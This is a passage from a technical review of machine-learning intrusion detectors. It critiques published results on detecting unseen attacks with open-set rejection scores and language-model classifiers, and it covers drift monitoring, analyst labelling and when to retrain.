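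Alsuwaiket also reports detecting 94.7% of attacks from 14 "unseen" patterns, including altered botnets and obfuscated malware. The patterns were synthetic, and several were variations on familiar attacks. Without knowing how they differed from the training data, a reader can't tell whether they tested more than the ability to detect altered versions of known attacks. The paper also gives inconsistent AUROC figures for deliberate evasion, 0.97 in one place and about 0.90 in another. These results are not good evidence that the detector recognises new attacks.

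A language model that is prompted without fine-tuning never trains on labelled traffic, so the split between known and new classes doesn't apply. In principle, prompting therefore directly tests what pretraining contributes. In *From Flows to Words*, Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) turned UNSW-NB15 flows into short descriptions and asked models with 1 to 7 billion weights to classify them. Without guidance, the models often gave every flow the same label.

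Written instructions and simple warning flags, such as "high packet rate", helped considerably. On 200 flows, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights was 78.5% accurate, catching 87 of 102 attacks but also flagging 28 of 98 benign flows. In a later run with 1,700 flows, a Qwen model caught all 849 attacks but flagged 750 of 851 benign flows, a false positive rate of 88%. XGBoost was 95% accurate on the dataset's official test set.

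The 7-billion-weight model's accuracy fell from 78.5% on 200 flows to 50.4% on 2,000, a drop too large to be explained by chance alone. Rehman and colleagues attribute the weaker results in larger tests to "scaling sensitivity", but the number of flows in a test shouldn't affect how a model classifies each one. The prompts or the mix of flows probably differed between runs. These models were also small even for 2025, so the experiment is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The same approach failed on domain names, where a pretrained model answered fewer than half of the yes-or-no questions correctly before fine-tuning.

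### Training on several datasets at once

One clear advantage of text input is that a language model can read records with different fields, while a table-based model needs the same columns in every dataset. Hu and colleagues used this to train BERTector on 400,000 records from KDD99, NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and the industrial dataset X-IIoTID. They compared it with versions trained only on NSL-KDD, using both BERT's standard tokenizer and one that splits records at field boundaries. The table gives accuracy.

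| Trained on | Tokenizer | Weights trained | NSL-KDD | KDD99 | UNSW-NB15 | X-IIoTID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | Standard | All | 98.2% | 85.0% | 12.0% | 39.6% |
| NSL-KDD | Standard | LoRA | 91.6% | 51.1% | 8.2% | 51.7% |
| NSL-KDD | Field-based | All | 99.8% | 84.7% | 77.4% | 45.2% |
| NSL-KDD | Field-based | LoRA | 99.3% | 93.0% | 70.6% | 57.5% |
| All four | Field-based | LoRA | 99.0% | 98.9% | 96.1% | 99.9% |

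Hu and colleagues describe the last row as generalisation, but the training data included records from all four datasets. The result shows that one small model can learn four datasets together, which is convenient for a team that protects several networks. To test generalisation, they would have had to leave one dataset out of training and test on it, counting KDD99 and NSL-KDD as one dataset because NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up version of KDD99.

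The first four rows do measure transfer to other datasets, and the results are poor. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed attacks. A model that flagged everything would score 12% if 12% of the records were attacks, so the 12.0% on UNSW-NB15 could come from misclassifying almost all benign traffic. Hu and colleagues report precision and recall only for NSL-KDD, and they didn't train any of the simpler models on the combined data. Converting all the recordings to NetFlow would make that possible for a tree model.

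### How much of the model to train

Fine-tuning may destroy some of what pretraining contributed. *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) examines this in image classifiers. A new classification layer starts with random weights, so early training steps also change the pretrained layers in arbitrary ways. This alters the features of inputs similar to the training examples more than those of unfamiliar inputs. The classification layer then fits the altered features and may not suit the features of unfamiliar inputs.

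In a study of ten datasets whose test data differed from the training data, full fine-tuning averaged 2% higher accuracy than a frozen model on familiar data and 7% lower accuracy on changed data. The proposed remedy was to train the classification layer first, with everything else frozen, and then fine-tune the whole model. Tomihari and Sato (2024) later analysed this two-step method in language models and found that the first step enlarges the weights of the classification layer, which reduces how much the pretrained features change in the second.

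LoRA's added matrices also change the model's features, so LoRA doesn't guarantee better transfer. In the BERTector table, LoRA beat full fine-tuning in three of the six comparisons on other datasets and lost in the remaining three. On UNSW-NB15, switching to the field-based tokenizer made a far larger difference than choosing between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

A builder can compare a frozen encoder, the two-step method, LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same held-out families, with several seeds and the same target FPR. The frozen encoder needs the least compute, because it processes each event only once and every later run trains only the small classification layer. But freezing can preserve only what the model learned in pretraining, so it is more likely to help with web requests than with byte counts.

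## Letting the detector answer "unknown"

Open-set detection adds the "none of these" answer that softmax lacks. Besides choosing a class, the system scores how unfamiliar the input is and replaces the label with "unknown" if the score passes a threshold. The builder can set the threshold using only known traffic, for example at a level that rejects 5% of it, but each score relies on an assumption about where new attacks will lie relative to that traffic.

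### Four scores and their assumptions

Maximum softmax probability is the easiest to add, because the detector already computes it. The rule rejects an input when

$$\max_k p_k < t$$

This works only for new attacks that fall near the boundary between known classes, where no class gets a high probability. The earlier toy detector gave SSH password guessing a higher probability of being benign than it gave an ordinary download, so any threshold that rejected the password guessing would also reject the download.

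The energy score uses the raw scores $z_k$ before softmax:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The rule rejects an input when $E$ is high, on the assumption that familiar inputs produce larger raw scores. Raw scores of 0.5 and 3.0 give the same probabilities as 5.5 and 8.0, but the energies are about −3.1 and −8.1, so the input with the larger scores counts as more familiar. However, cross-entropy depends only on the differences between raw scores. Adding five to all of them leaves the loss unchanged, so ordinary fine-tuning doesn't force familiar inputs to have low energy.

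A third option measures distance in the encoder's space. The builder averages the summary vectors $h$ of each training class to get a centre $\mu_k$, estimates how the vectors spread around the centres (the covariance matrix $\Sigma$), and rejects inputs with a large Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre:

$$D(x) = \min_k \sqrt{(h-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k)}$$

This measures distance in units of the usual spread in each direction. If vectors in a class typically vary by 1 unit in one direction and 10 in another, a point 5 units from the center is far outside the class in the first direction and well inside it in the second.

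Measuring the distance to each class's centre assumes that each class forms a single oval cloud and that new attacks land outside all of them. Benign traffic may instead form several clouds, for example one each for web browsing, backups and video calls, with its overall centre in the empty space between them. An attack that landed near that centre would look typical. Measuring the distance to the nearest training examples avoids this problem. Neither method helps if fine-tuning has discarded whatever distinguishes the new attack from normal traffic, which is called feature collapse.

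The fourth option is a separate model of benign traffic, which estimates the probability $p_b(x)$ of seeing an input on a normal day and rejects it when

$$-\log p_b(x) > t$$

A model trained only on benign traffic doesn't depend on features chosen to separate known attacks. But it relies on attacks being less probable than nearly all benign traffic, which fails when attackers imitate ordinary use or when harmless traffic varies widely. Zaro's two benign-only detectors caught at most about a tenth of held-out attacks at a 1% false positive rate. *Self-Supervised Learning of Graph Representations for Network Intrusion Detection* also gives the model the connections around each flow, which could expose an attack whose packet counts look normal.

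### Results on held-out attacks

Matejek, Gehani and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-NID*, compared these kinds of score on individual packets from CIC-IDS2017. They trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on payload bytes and selected header fields, leaving out one attack at a time. Their own safeguard is a normalizing flow, a network that calculates how probable each of the transformer's internal vectors is by mapping them onto a simple bell-shaped distribution through reversible steps. They fitted one flow to benign packets and another to attacks, and checked each new packet against the flow for its predicted label.

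The table gives the share of new-attack packets rejected at a threshold that also rejects 5% of known traffic.

| Score | FTP password guessing | SSH password guessing | Infiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.2% | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| Energy | 0.2% | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 94.9% | 71.3% |
| Normalizing flow | 100% | 100% | 77.9% |

The AUROC of the softmax score was between 0.19 and 0.40, below chance for all three attacks, because the transformer usually assigned higher confidence to the new attacks than to known traffic.

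The good results for the other two scores should be discounted somewhat. Matejek and colleagues tested only three attacks, chosen because detection collapsed without training examples of them, and the table uses whichever internal layer worked best for each. Someone building a detector wouldn't know that layer in advance, although Matejek and colleagues recommend intermediate layers because the last one showed some feature collapse. The results also depend heavily on the encoder. On a convolutional network, Mahalanobis distance rejected only 26% of the FTP packets and 24% of the SSH packets.

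Corsini and Yang (2023), in *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?*, tested six out-of-distribution scores on flow records. They trained a small neural network on benign traffic and three attacks from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, then repeated this with two other sets of three attacks. They let each score reject 5% of known traffic. Distance to the nearest training examples worked best overall. With ordinary cross-entropy training, it rejected 60% to 84% of unknown attack flows, depending on which attacks the network was trained on.

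These averages cover very different results for individual attacks. In the first set-up, the nearest-neighbour score rejected every SSH password-guessing flow but only 1% of flows from SlowHTTPTest, a denial-of-service attack. The classifier may well have labelled SlowHTTPTest as FTP password guessing, which would still raise an alarm. FTP password guessing was in the training data, and both attacks left only failed connections in this dataset. Reports of rejection rates should therefore also give the share of new attacks that the classifier labels as some other attack.

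Corsini and Yang also tried rejecting a flow if any of twelve combinations of model and score rejected it. This caught 93% to 99% of unknown attack flows on the two networks they tested, but the FPR on benign validation traffic rose from 5% to as much as 36%, compared with the 46% expected if the twelve were independent. A smaller set of three caught nearly as much with about half the false positives, which is still far too many.

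They found that an easy change to training, teaching the network to name each attack instead of grouping all attacks into one class, raised the nearest-neighbour score's rejection of unknown attacks by 9 to 12 points. Learning to tell known attacks apart apparently preserves differences that training only to separate benign traffic from attacks can discard.

The energy-based flow classifier of Souza and colleagues uses a statistical model, borrowed from physics, of which feature values tend to occur together. Its energy is unrelated to the energy score above. Each class has its own model, and a flow gets a high energy if its combination of values is unusual for that class. The classifier assigns the flow to the class with the lowest energy, but labels it "suspicious" if that energy is above the 95th percentile for the class's training flows.

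With the original CIC-IDS2017 features, the detector marked most held-out attacks as suspicious but missed nearly all bots, port scans and web attacks. With a second feature set, taken from packet headers, its AUROC was 0.992 on bots and averaged 0.859 over six attacks. On the same set, a neural network designed to reject unknown traffic averaged 0.938 and maximum softmax averaged 0.397. An AUROC below 0.5 means that softmax confidence tended to be higher on new attacks than on known traffic, which also happened in one other study.

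### SiamXBERT: treating known attacks as unknown

Ali, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Unknown Attack Detection in IoT Networks Using Pretrained Language Models*, applied distance-based rejection to a fine-tuned language model. Their system, SiamXBERT, uses SecBERT, a relative of BERT pretrained on security text. It works as follows:

1. Write each flow as a comma-separated row of values from flow statistics and packet headers, without addresses or timestamps.
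2. Fine-tune one copy of SecBERT for each known attack class, using only that class and benign traffic.
3. Train each copy on triplets: an anchor $a$, another example $p$ from the same class, and an example $n$ from the other class. The model is "Siamese" because the same weights encode all three.
4. Choose a similarity threshold by pretending that each known attack in turn is unknown.
5. Compare each new flow with stored examples of the known classes, using every model. If the average similarity is below the threshold, answer "unknown"; otherwise, take a majority vote on the class.

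With cosine similarity $s$ and a margin $m$, the usual form of the triplet loss is

$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; s(a,n) - s(a,p) + m\bigr)$$

If the anchor's similarity is 0.8 to its own class and 0.6 to the other, a margin of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.1. Training then raises the first similarity and lowers the second until the gap reaches 0.3.

For step 4, Ali and colleagues treated one known attack as unknown by setting aside its model, and used the remaining models to score that attack and benign traffic. They tried every threshold from 0.10 to 0.80 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one with the best F1 for that attack. They repeated this for every known attack and averaged the thresholds. The procedure therefore uses no data from the attacks in the final test.

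This is a good idea that other detectors could copy, but the calibration data contains no known attacks apart from the one treated as unknown, so a threshold is not penalized for rejecting other known attacks. F1 also depends on the mix of traffic, so a threshold that is best when new attacks are common will reject far too much on a network where they are rare.

Averaging the similarities risks rejecting a flow even when one model gives it a high similarity. Suppose four models give similarities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 for a flow. The average is 0.40, so a threshold of 0.45 would reject it. With 24 models, a single high similarity would raise the average even less.

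Ali and colleagues trained on 100 labelled examples per class and repeated each experiment with ten seeds. CICIoT2023, recorded on a network of 105 smart devices, supplied 24 known attack classes, benign traffic and nine unknown attacks. IoT-23 supplied four known attack classes, benign traffic and another nine unknown attacks. Each run tested 450 known and 450 unknown flows from CICIoT2023, and 189 of each from IoT-23.

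SiamXBERT rejected 26.8% of known traffic on CICIoT2023 and 5.9% on IoT-23. Only 18 of the 450 known flows from CICIoT2023 and 41 of the 189 from IoT-23 were benign, so these rates mostly describe known attacks and are very weak evidence of how often it would reject benign traffic.

SiamXBERT's best F1 for unknown attacks was 0.388 on CICIoT2023 and 0.536 on IoT-23. Recall was about 0.8 on both, but precision was only 0.255 and 0.484. The calculation compares one unknown attack at a time with all the known flows. On CICIoT2023, it caught about 41 of the 50 flows from a typical unknown attack and wrongly rejected about 121 known flows, so about a quarter of the rejected flows came from the unknown attack. If the calculation counted all nine unknown attacks together, that share would be about three quarters for the same detector.

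### Comparison with five other methods

Ali and colleagues compared SiamXBERT with SAFE-NID and four other systems. ACGAN and RFG-HELAD use generative networks, CLOSR rejects flows by their distance from known classes in a space learned from scratch, and IDS-Agent combines a general-purpose language model with ordinary classifiers. The table gives F1 for unknown attacks after training on either 100 examples per known class or 10% of the available flows. The last row gives the calculated F1 for a baseline that rejects every flow.

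| Method | CICIoT2023, 100 per class | CICIoT2023, 10% | IoT-23, 100 per class | IoT-23, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamXBERT | 0.388 | 0.379 | 0.536 | 0.450 |
| IDS-Agent | 0.210 | 0.238 | 0.072 | 0.093 |
| ACGAN | 0.182 | 0.186 | 0.156 | 0.357 |
| RFG-HELAD | 0.140 | 0.196 | 0.277 | 0.205 |
| CLOSR | 0.115 | 0.238 | 0.390 | 0.373 |
| SAFE-NID | 0.081 | 0.190 | 0.372 | 0.550 |
| Reject everything | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.156 | 0.156 |

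With 100 examples per class on CICIoT2023, only SiamXBERT and IDS-Agent beat rejecting every flow. SiamXBERT's lead there is convincing because even the worst of its 36 configurations scored 0.279.

SiamXBERT's lead on IoT-23 is less certain. Ali and colleagues chose its configuration using the same unknown attacks used in the comparison, and its scores ranged from 0.247 to 0.536 depending on the configuration. Its advantage over SAFE-NID was not statistically significant, and SAFE-NID scored higher with more training data, although the results for 10% of the flows come from single runs.

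Some of the unknown classes in IoT-23 were also tiny. ACGAN's scores for the individual classes match those of a detector that rejects everything, so the number of test flows in each class can be calculated from them: 50, 50, 50, 18, 11, 6, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to the 189 in the test. The average gives a class with one flow as much weight as a class with 50.

Pretraining helped SiamXBERT. With the same features and settings, SecBERT's F1 was higher than that of an identical network with random starting weights, by 0.113 on CICIoT2023 and 0.144 on IoT-23. SecBERT also beat ordinary BERT by 0.042 on CICIoT2023, but the difference on IoT-23 was inconclusive. A transformer that received the numbers directly, not as text, had an F1 0.125 lower than SecBERT's on CICIoT2023 but 0.182 higher on IoT-23. Since the text consisted only of values separated by commas, pretraining may have helped mainly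 by making a large network easier to train on 100 examples per class.

Transfer between datasets worked much better in one direction than the other. F1 was 0.816 when Ali and colleagues trained on IoT-23 and took the unknown attacks from CICIoT2023, but 0.192 when they swapped the datasets. Recall was almost identical, at 0.863 and 0.857. F1 was lower after the swap because the detector wrongly rejected 26.7% of known traffic as unknown, compared with 6.3% before, and because of the tiny classes in IoT-23. With 50 flows in every unknown class, the lower F1 would have been about 0.40.

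In the successful direction, increasing the training data to 10% of the IoT-23 flows lowered F1 from 0.816 to 0.360, because recall on the CICIoT2023 attacks fell to 0.258. This result comes from a single run, but it suggests that a larger sample of known traffic may not improve the rejection of new attacks.

### Language-model agents

Some systems use a language model to weigh evidence from other tools. *IDS-Agent* (Li, 2024) reports a recall of 0.61 on zero-day attacks. According to Ali and colleagues, the agent used GPT-4o to interpret the outputs of six classifiers, and Anomaly-Agent, a similar system for industrial devices, reached a recall of 0.65 with the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. These figures can't be compared with SiamXBERT's F1, because a system can raise its recall by rejecting more traffic.

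The direct comparison was less favourable to IDS-Agent, and a newer language model barely changed the result. With 10% of the data, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-6-luna raised F1 from 0.217 to 0.238 on CICIoT2023 and lowered it from 0.104 to 0.093 on IoT-23. The classifiers are a likely bottleneck, because if all six confidently label a new attack as benign, the language model has little evidence that the label is wrong.

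### When new attacks are rare

Most of these experiments rejected about 5% of known traffic. Even at a false positive rate of 1%, a detector would raise 10,000 false alarms a day on a network with a million benign flows a day. If a new attack produces 100 flows that day and the detector catches 40% of them, the team gets 10,040 alarms, of which only 40, or 0.4%, are real.

The same arithmetic applies to SAFE-NID's best result. Its test had 1,624 packets of known traffic for every packet of FTP password guessing. At a 5% rejection rate, the safeguard caught all the password-guessing packets, but it also wrongly rejected about 81 packets of known traffic for each one it caught.

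A team can lower the FPR, but the detector will then usually catch fewer attacks. The team can also apply rejection only to sensitive machines. The table shows both options, using invented detection rates and assuming that the sensitive machines receive 2% of the benign traffic and half of the attack traffic.

| Rule | Detection rate | False alarms per day | True alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
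|---|---|---|---|---|
| All machines, 1% FPR | 40% | 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% |
| All machines, 0.1% FPR | 20% | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |
| All machines, 0.01% FPR | 5% | 100 | 5 | 4.8% |
| Sensitive machines, 1% FPR | 40% | 200 | 20 | 9.1% |
| Sensitive machines, 0.1% FPR | 20% | 20 | 10 | 33.3% |

Limiting rejection to sensitive machines helps most in this example, but only because the attack reaches them. If the attack stayed on office laptops, the last two rows would have no true alarms. Matejek and colleagues suggest a similar division to save time, in which the full system protects mail servers and stores of personal data, and a faster network with a softmax check protects less sensitive services. Their transformer took about 2.4 milliseconds per packet, compared with 0.14 for the simplest network. The safeguard added less than 0.1 milliseconds.

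Grouping alarms also reduces the work. Suppose the 10,000 false alarms come from 400 combinations of source machine and destination service, and the 40 true ones come from one other combination. Analysts then have 401 cases to review instead of 10,040 alarms. At five minutes each, that takes 33 hours instead of 837. Grouping doesn't make the detector more accurate, though. Only 0.25% of the cases are real, compared with 0.4% of the alarms.

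The team could go further and review only groups with at least 20 rejected flows. If 40 of the false groups were that large, one case in 41 would be real. But analysts would never see an intruder who produces five unusual flows.

### Unfamiliar does not mean malicious

All these scores measure how unfamiliar traffic is, and new harmless software is unfamiliar too. If a company installs a new backup program on 500 machines, a detector that rejects unfamiliar flows may raise alarms about all 500 on the first night. Lowering the FPR on last month's traffic doesn't prevent this, because that traffic didn't include the program.

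This effect can be large when a detector is tested on a second network. The detectors that Corsini and Yang trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 rejected more than 70% of the benign traffic from CIC-IDS2017. They also rejected nearly all of its attacks, including types they had been trained on, so their scores largely reflected the change of network.

SAFE-NID had the same problem. After training on UNSW-NB15, it rejected 73% of packets from CIC-IDS2017, and when the datasets were swapped, it rejected 78%. Half of the packets in each test were benign, so even if it rejected every attack packet, it also rejected at least 46% of the benign packets in the first test and 55% in the second.

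SiamXBERT's F1 of 0.816 may partly reflect this effect. All the known flows in that test came from IoT-23 and all the unknown attacks from CICIoT2023, so the system could have scored well just by recognising the network. Adding benign flows from CICIoT2023 would have shown whether the system could tell a new attack from benign traffic on the same unfamiliar network.

Even a perfect measure of unfamiliarity would miss malicious traffic that looks familiar, such as a login with a stolen password. Corsini and Yang left the infiltration attack out of their results because, with the features they used, neither the classifier nor the rejection scores detected it well.

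A system should report "unknown" separately from "attack", so that analysts can check unknown traffic against information that the traffic doesn't contain. With a list of recent software installations, an analyst could quickly trace unfamiliar flows to a new backup program. If the same flows came from one machine where nobody had installed anything, they would deserve much more attention.

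## After deployment: noticing drift and retraining

Most of the traffic a deployed detector classifies never gets a confirmed label, so its owners can't calculate recall day to day. They have to look for other signs of drift, get analysts to label some of the new traffic, and decide whether a retrained model should replace the old one.

### Signals that need no labels

The simplest check compares the recent values of each input field with its values in a reference period, such as the month that supplied the training data. The population stability index (PSI) sorts the reference values into bins, often ten bins of equal size. If bin $i$ holds a share $p_i$ of the reference traffic and $q_i$ of the recent traffic, then

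$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

By convention, a value below 0.10 means negligible drift and 0.25 or more means severe drift. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* points out that these limits are rules of thumb, not statistical tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \sup_x |F_{\text{ref}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x)|$$

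If 30% of reference flows and 80% of recent flows have fewer than ten packets, $D$ is at least 0.5.

Both statistics respond to covariate shift, such as the arrival of a new video-call service, and to harmless technical changes, such as an update to the software that extracts the flows. Neither can detect pure concept shift, as with the hijacked update server, because the input distributions don't change.

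A rare new attack barely moves the KS statistic or PSI. If it makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the traffic and everything else stays the same, the cumulative distribution of any field can shift by at most $\varepsilon$. For 100 attack flows among a million, that limit is 0.0001, while chance alone produces a KS statistic of about 0.001 between two samples of a million flows. PSI is even less sensitive. If every attack flow fell into one of ten bins, the attack would have to make up about an eighth of all traffic for PSI to reach 0.10.

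A team can also track the model's average confidence, which falls when traffic moves towards the decision boundary. But the model can be highly confident when it classifies a new attack, as the toy detector was with password guessing, so many such attacks could raise the average.

Conformal methods compare each event with past examples of the class that the model assigned to it. Transcend, a system for malware classifiers, needs a non-conformity measure $a(x)$, which is higher the worse an event fits its class. The event's credibility is the share of the $n$ reference examples that fit no better:

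$$p(x) = \frac{|\{j : a_j \ge a(x)\}|}{n}$$

If 30 of 1,000 benign reference flows fit as badly as a new flow or worse, the new flow's credibility is 0.03. When traffic hasn't changed, about 5% of events should have a credibility below 0.05, so a larger share suggests drift. *Transcending Transcend* sets doubtful events aside until an expert examines them.

This works only with a suitable non-conformity measure. In *CADE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) ran Transcend with a measure based on softmax probability. With that measure, the password guessing in the toy detector example would get a high credibility, because it would fit the benign class better than most downloads do.

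| Signal | Responds to | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| PSI or KS on input fields | Large changes in ordinary traffic or in the mix of attacks | Small attacks; a new meaning for the same input |
| Average confidence | Traffic moving towards the decision boundary | Attacks that the model confidently labels benign |
| Rejection rate | Traffic unlike the training data, harmful or not | Attacks that resemble known traffic |
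| Credibility | Events that fit their assigned class badly | Attacks that the chosen measure scores as typical |

A detector can reject every flow in an attack without noticeably changing the daily rejection rate. If it rejects 5% of a million ordinary flows and all of 100 attack flows, the rate rises from 5.00% to 5.01%, which is less than its normal random variation. Somebody has to examine the rejected flows individually to find the attack.

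### Good calibration, poor detection

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b|$$

*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* tested whether repairing calibration also repairs detection, using the random forest that had labelled almost all of the 2019 DDoS floods benign. The floods came from two CIC-DDoS2019 captures that also contain a little benign traffic. PSI between the forest's training data and these captures was at least 0.25 for 36 of the 45 shared features, and the largest KS statistic was 0.79.

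The author then took the earliest 1%, 5% or 10% of each capture as a labelled buffer and used it to adjust the model's probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores and leaves the forest unchanged. The rest of each capture served as test data.

The main measure of detection was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

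It is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. The table also gives AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve averaged over both classes, which measures how well the scores rank the flows.

| Capture | Buffer | ECE | MCC | AUPRC | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 0.928 | −0.043 | 0.551 | 0.6% |
| First | 1% | 0.407 | 0.065 | 0.540 | 3.7% |
| First | 5% | 0.140 | 0.262 | 0.540 | 14.7% |
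| First | 10% | 0.108 | 0.249 | 0.539 | 18.6% |
| Second | None | 0.906 | −0.078 | 0.874 | 0.8% |
| Second | 1% | 0.224 | 0.712 | 0.870 | 17.7% |
| Second | 5% | 0.039 | 0.694 | 0.870 | 26.8% |
| Second | 10% | 0.023 | 0.693 | 0.870 | 26.8% |

Without a buffer, the model did slightly worse than chance on both captures. The largest buffer brought calibration error down to 0.11 or less on both. MCC reached 0.71 on the second capture but only 0.26 on the first.

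AUPRC suggests this happened because the scores in the second capture already separated attacks from benign flows fairly well, but the threshold was in the wrong place. In the first capture, the ranking was close to chance, which Platt scaling can't fix.

Calibration error did not indicate which model was better. With the 1% buffer, the second capture had twice the lowest calibration error of the first, but nearly three times the MCC. About 97% of these flows were attacks, so a program that gave every flow a 97% attack probability would be almost perfectly calibrated yet flag all benign traffic as attacks. Low calibration error therefore doesn't prove that a detector can tell attacks from benign traffic. High confidence on unlabeled traffic is even weaker evidence, because calibration error can't be measured without labels.

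The repair was also less practical than the percentages make it seem. A 1% buffer contained about 21,000 labelled flows in the first capture and 12,000 in the second. Even the better model flagged at least 17.7% of benign traffic. The author recommends retraining as the default response to drift, although the experiment didn't test it.

### Choosing events for analysts to label

*Learn to Adapt* estimates that labelling 0.01% of a million daily web events, or 100 events, would take eight hours of continuous work. That is about five minutes per event, so it matters a great deal which events are chosen for labelling.

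CADE ranks events by how far they are from every known class. It trains an autoencoder that compresses each event to a short vector, with an extra loss for pairs of training events. For a pair at distance $d$ in the compressed space, the extra loss is

$$(1-y)\,d^2 + y\,\max(0,\,m-d)^2$$

where $y$ is 0 if the two events share a class and 1 if they don't. Training pulls events of the same class together and pushes different classes apart until they are at least $m$ from each other.

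CADE then measures a new event's distance $d_i$ to the centre of each class $i$ and compares it with the typical distance $\tilde d_i$ of that class's training events:

$$A_i = \frac{|d_i - \tilde d_i|}{\text{MAD}_i}$$

$\text{MAD}_i$, the median absolute deviation, measures how much those distances usually vary. An event counts as drifting if $A_i$ exceeds 3.5 for every class. Analysts start with the events farthest from their nearest class.

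Yang and colleagues tested CADE on part of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, holding out SSH password guessing, the Hulk flood and infiltration in turn. CADE's precision averaged 0.98 and its recall 0.93. Its F1 was 0.96, compared with 0.74 for an ordinary autoencoder and 0.65 for Transcend.

Transcend's recall averaged 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which would result from detecting every instance of two attacks and none of the third.

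CADE's precision depended on new attacks being common. By the dataset's class counts, the held-out attack made up at least a quarter of the flows in every test. If CADE had its average precision and recall on SSH password guessing, it would have wrongly selected about 220 of some 24,000 known flows, or 0.9%. At that rate, analysts on a network with a million benign flows a day would have 9,000 harmless flows to check daily, however few attacks there were.

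CADE also helps analysts understand why an event was flagged as drifting. It searches for a small set of features that, when replaced with values from a typical known event, bring the drifting event as close as possible to its nearest class. For infiltration, replacing the chosen features cut the average distance from 11.7 to 2.3, while replacing random ones only cut it to 11.5. An analyst who sees which features make a flow unusual can probably label it faster.

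*INSOMNIA* (Andresini, Loglisci and Appice, 2021) went further with a detector that updates continuously. It uses active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the events most worth labelling, to shorten the delay before an update. It also estimates some labels to reduce the analysts' work. Estimated labels are riskiest for new attacks, because if the current model labels a new attack benign and that label becomes training data, the next model learns the mistake.

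### What an update can break

Further training on new attacks can make a model worse at detecting old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *LLM-based Continuous Intrusion Detection Framework for Next-Gen Networks*, Adjewa, Esseghir and Merghem-Boulahia (2024) updated a language model in stages. They kept the first four layers of BERT and trained one copy to separate attacks from benign traffic and another to classify the type of attack. The system grouped unfamiliar attacks into clusters and added an output class for each.

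The first batch of unfamiliar traffic contained two flooding attacks, Hulk and HOIC, but the system divided it into four clusters. After the update, the model assigned some flows from an older flooding attack, LOIC-HTTP, to one of the new clusters. Adjewa and colleagues attribute this to overlapping features. The misassigned flows would still raise an alarm, so this error is much less serious than labelling an old attack benign.

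Accuracy was 95.6% after the new clusters were in place. But the batches were chosen to contain unknown attacks, so this figure doesn't measure how well the system would notice a new attack among benign traffic.

Including old examples in every update is the usual protection against forgetting, but it can slow adaptation. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) compared training only on current traffic with "50/50 replay", which mixes old and current traffic equally. In its tests on CIC-IDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT, one kind of traffic gradually replaced another. Replay gave higher balanced accuracy than never updating the model, but 0.9 to 2.1 points lower than training on current traffic alone.

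Replay may still help on a real network, where last year's attack can return. In the test, the old traffic disappeared as new traffic replaced it, so a model lost nothing by forgetting it. A team can avoid some of the harm from replay by adding old examples to the new ones instead of replacing half of the new ones.

Recent traffic can also be poor training data. Michel and colleagues retrained XGBoost on each half-week of UGR16 and tested it on the next. In the worst interval, its MCC fell to 0.046 with basic flow features and 0.088 with their stable features. A model trained only on the first two days with the stable features scored 0.316 in that interval.

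Their method gives each feature a stability score, which falls if the feature's distribution changes between intervals or drifts from its starting point. They kept features that scored above 0.75 and were also useful to XGBoost. The method doesn't update the model or choose events for analysts. They appear to have calculated stability over the whole recording, including the test weeks, which a team choosing features in advance couldn't do. A feature's relationship to attacks can also change while its distribution stays stable.

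An attacker can exploit automatic updates by poisoning the training data. *Learn to Adapt* describes an attacker who controls some sensors in an industrial plant and changes their readings slowly enough to avoid alarms. The system records the false readings as normal, and the next model learns from them.

The same trick could work against CADE's score. Suppose benign events have a typical distance of 2 and a MAD of 0.5. An attack at distance 5 then scores 6, above the limit of 3.5. If planted "benign" events raise the typical distance to 2.5 and the MAD to 1, the same attack scores only 2.5. A few odd values barely change a median, so the attacker would have to supply a sizeable share of the class, which is much easier with 100 examples than with 60,000. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) studies attacks on malware drift detectors, including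 CADE.

### Is the new model better?

A drift alarm means that traffic has changed, but a retrained model will not necessarily do better. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues measured the effect of replacing a model trained on 2,000 flows per class. Their models were support vector machines, and half of the flows in every test window were attacks. The table gives the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, compared with keeping the old model.

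| Traffic | Flows per class for the new model | CIC-IDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 512 | −1.70 | −0.65 | −0.24 |
| Unchanged | 512, plus a release test | −0.03 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Unchanged | 2,000 | +0.19 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Changed | 512 | +8.90 | +2.13 | +1.44 |
| Changed | 2,000 | +9.72 | +3.79 | +2.44 |

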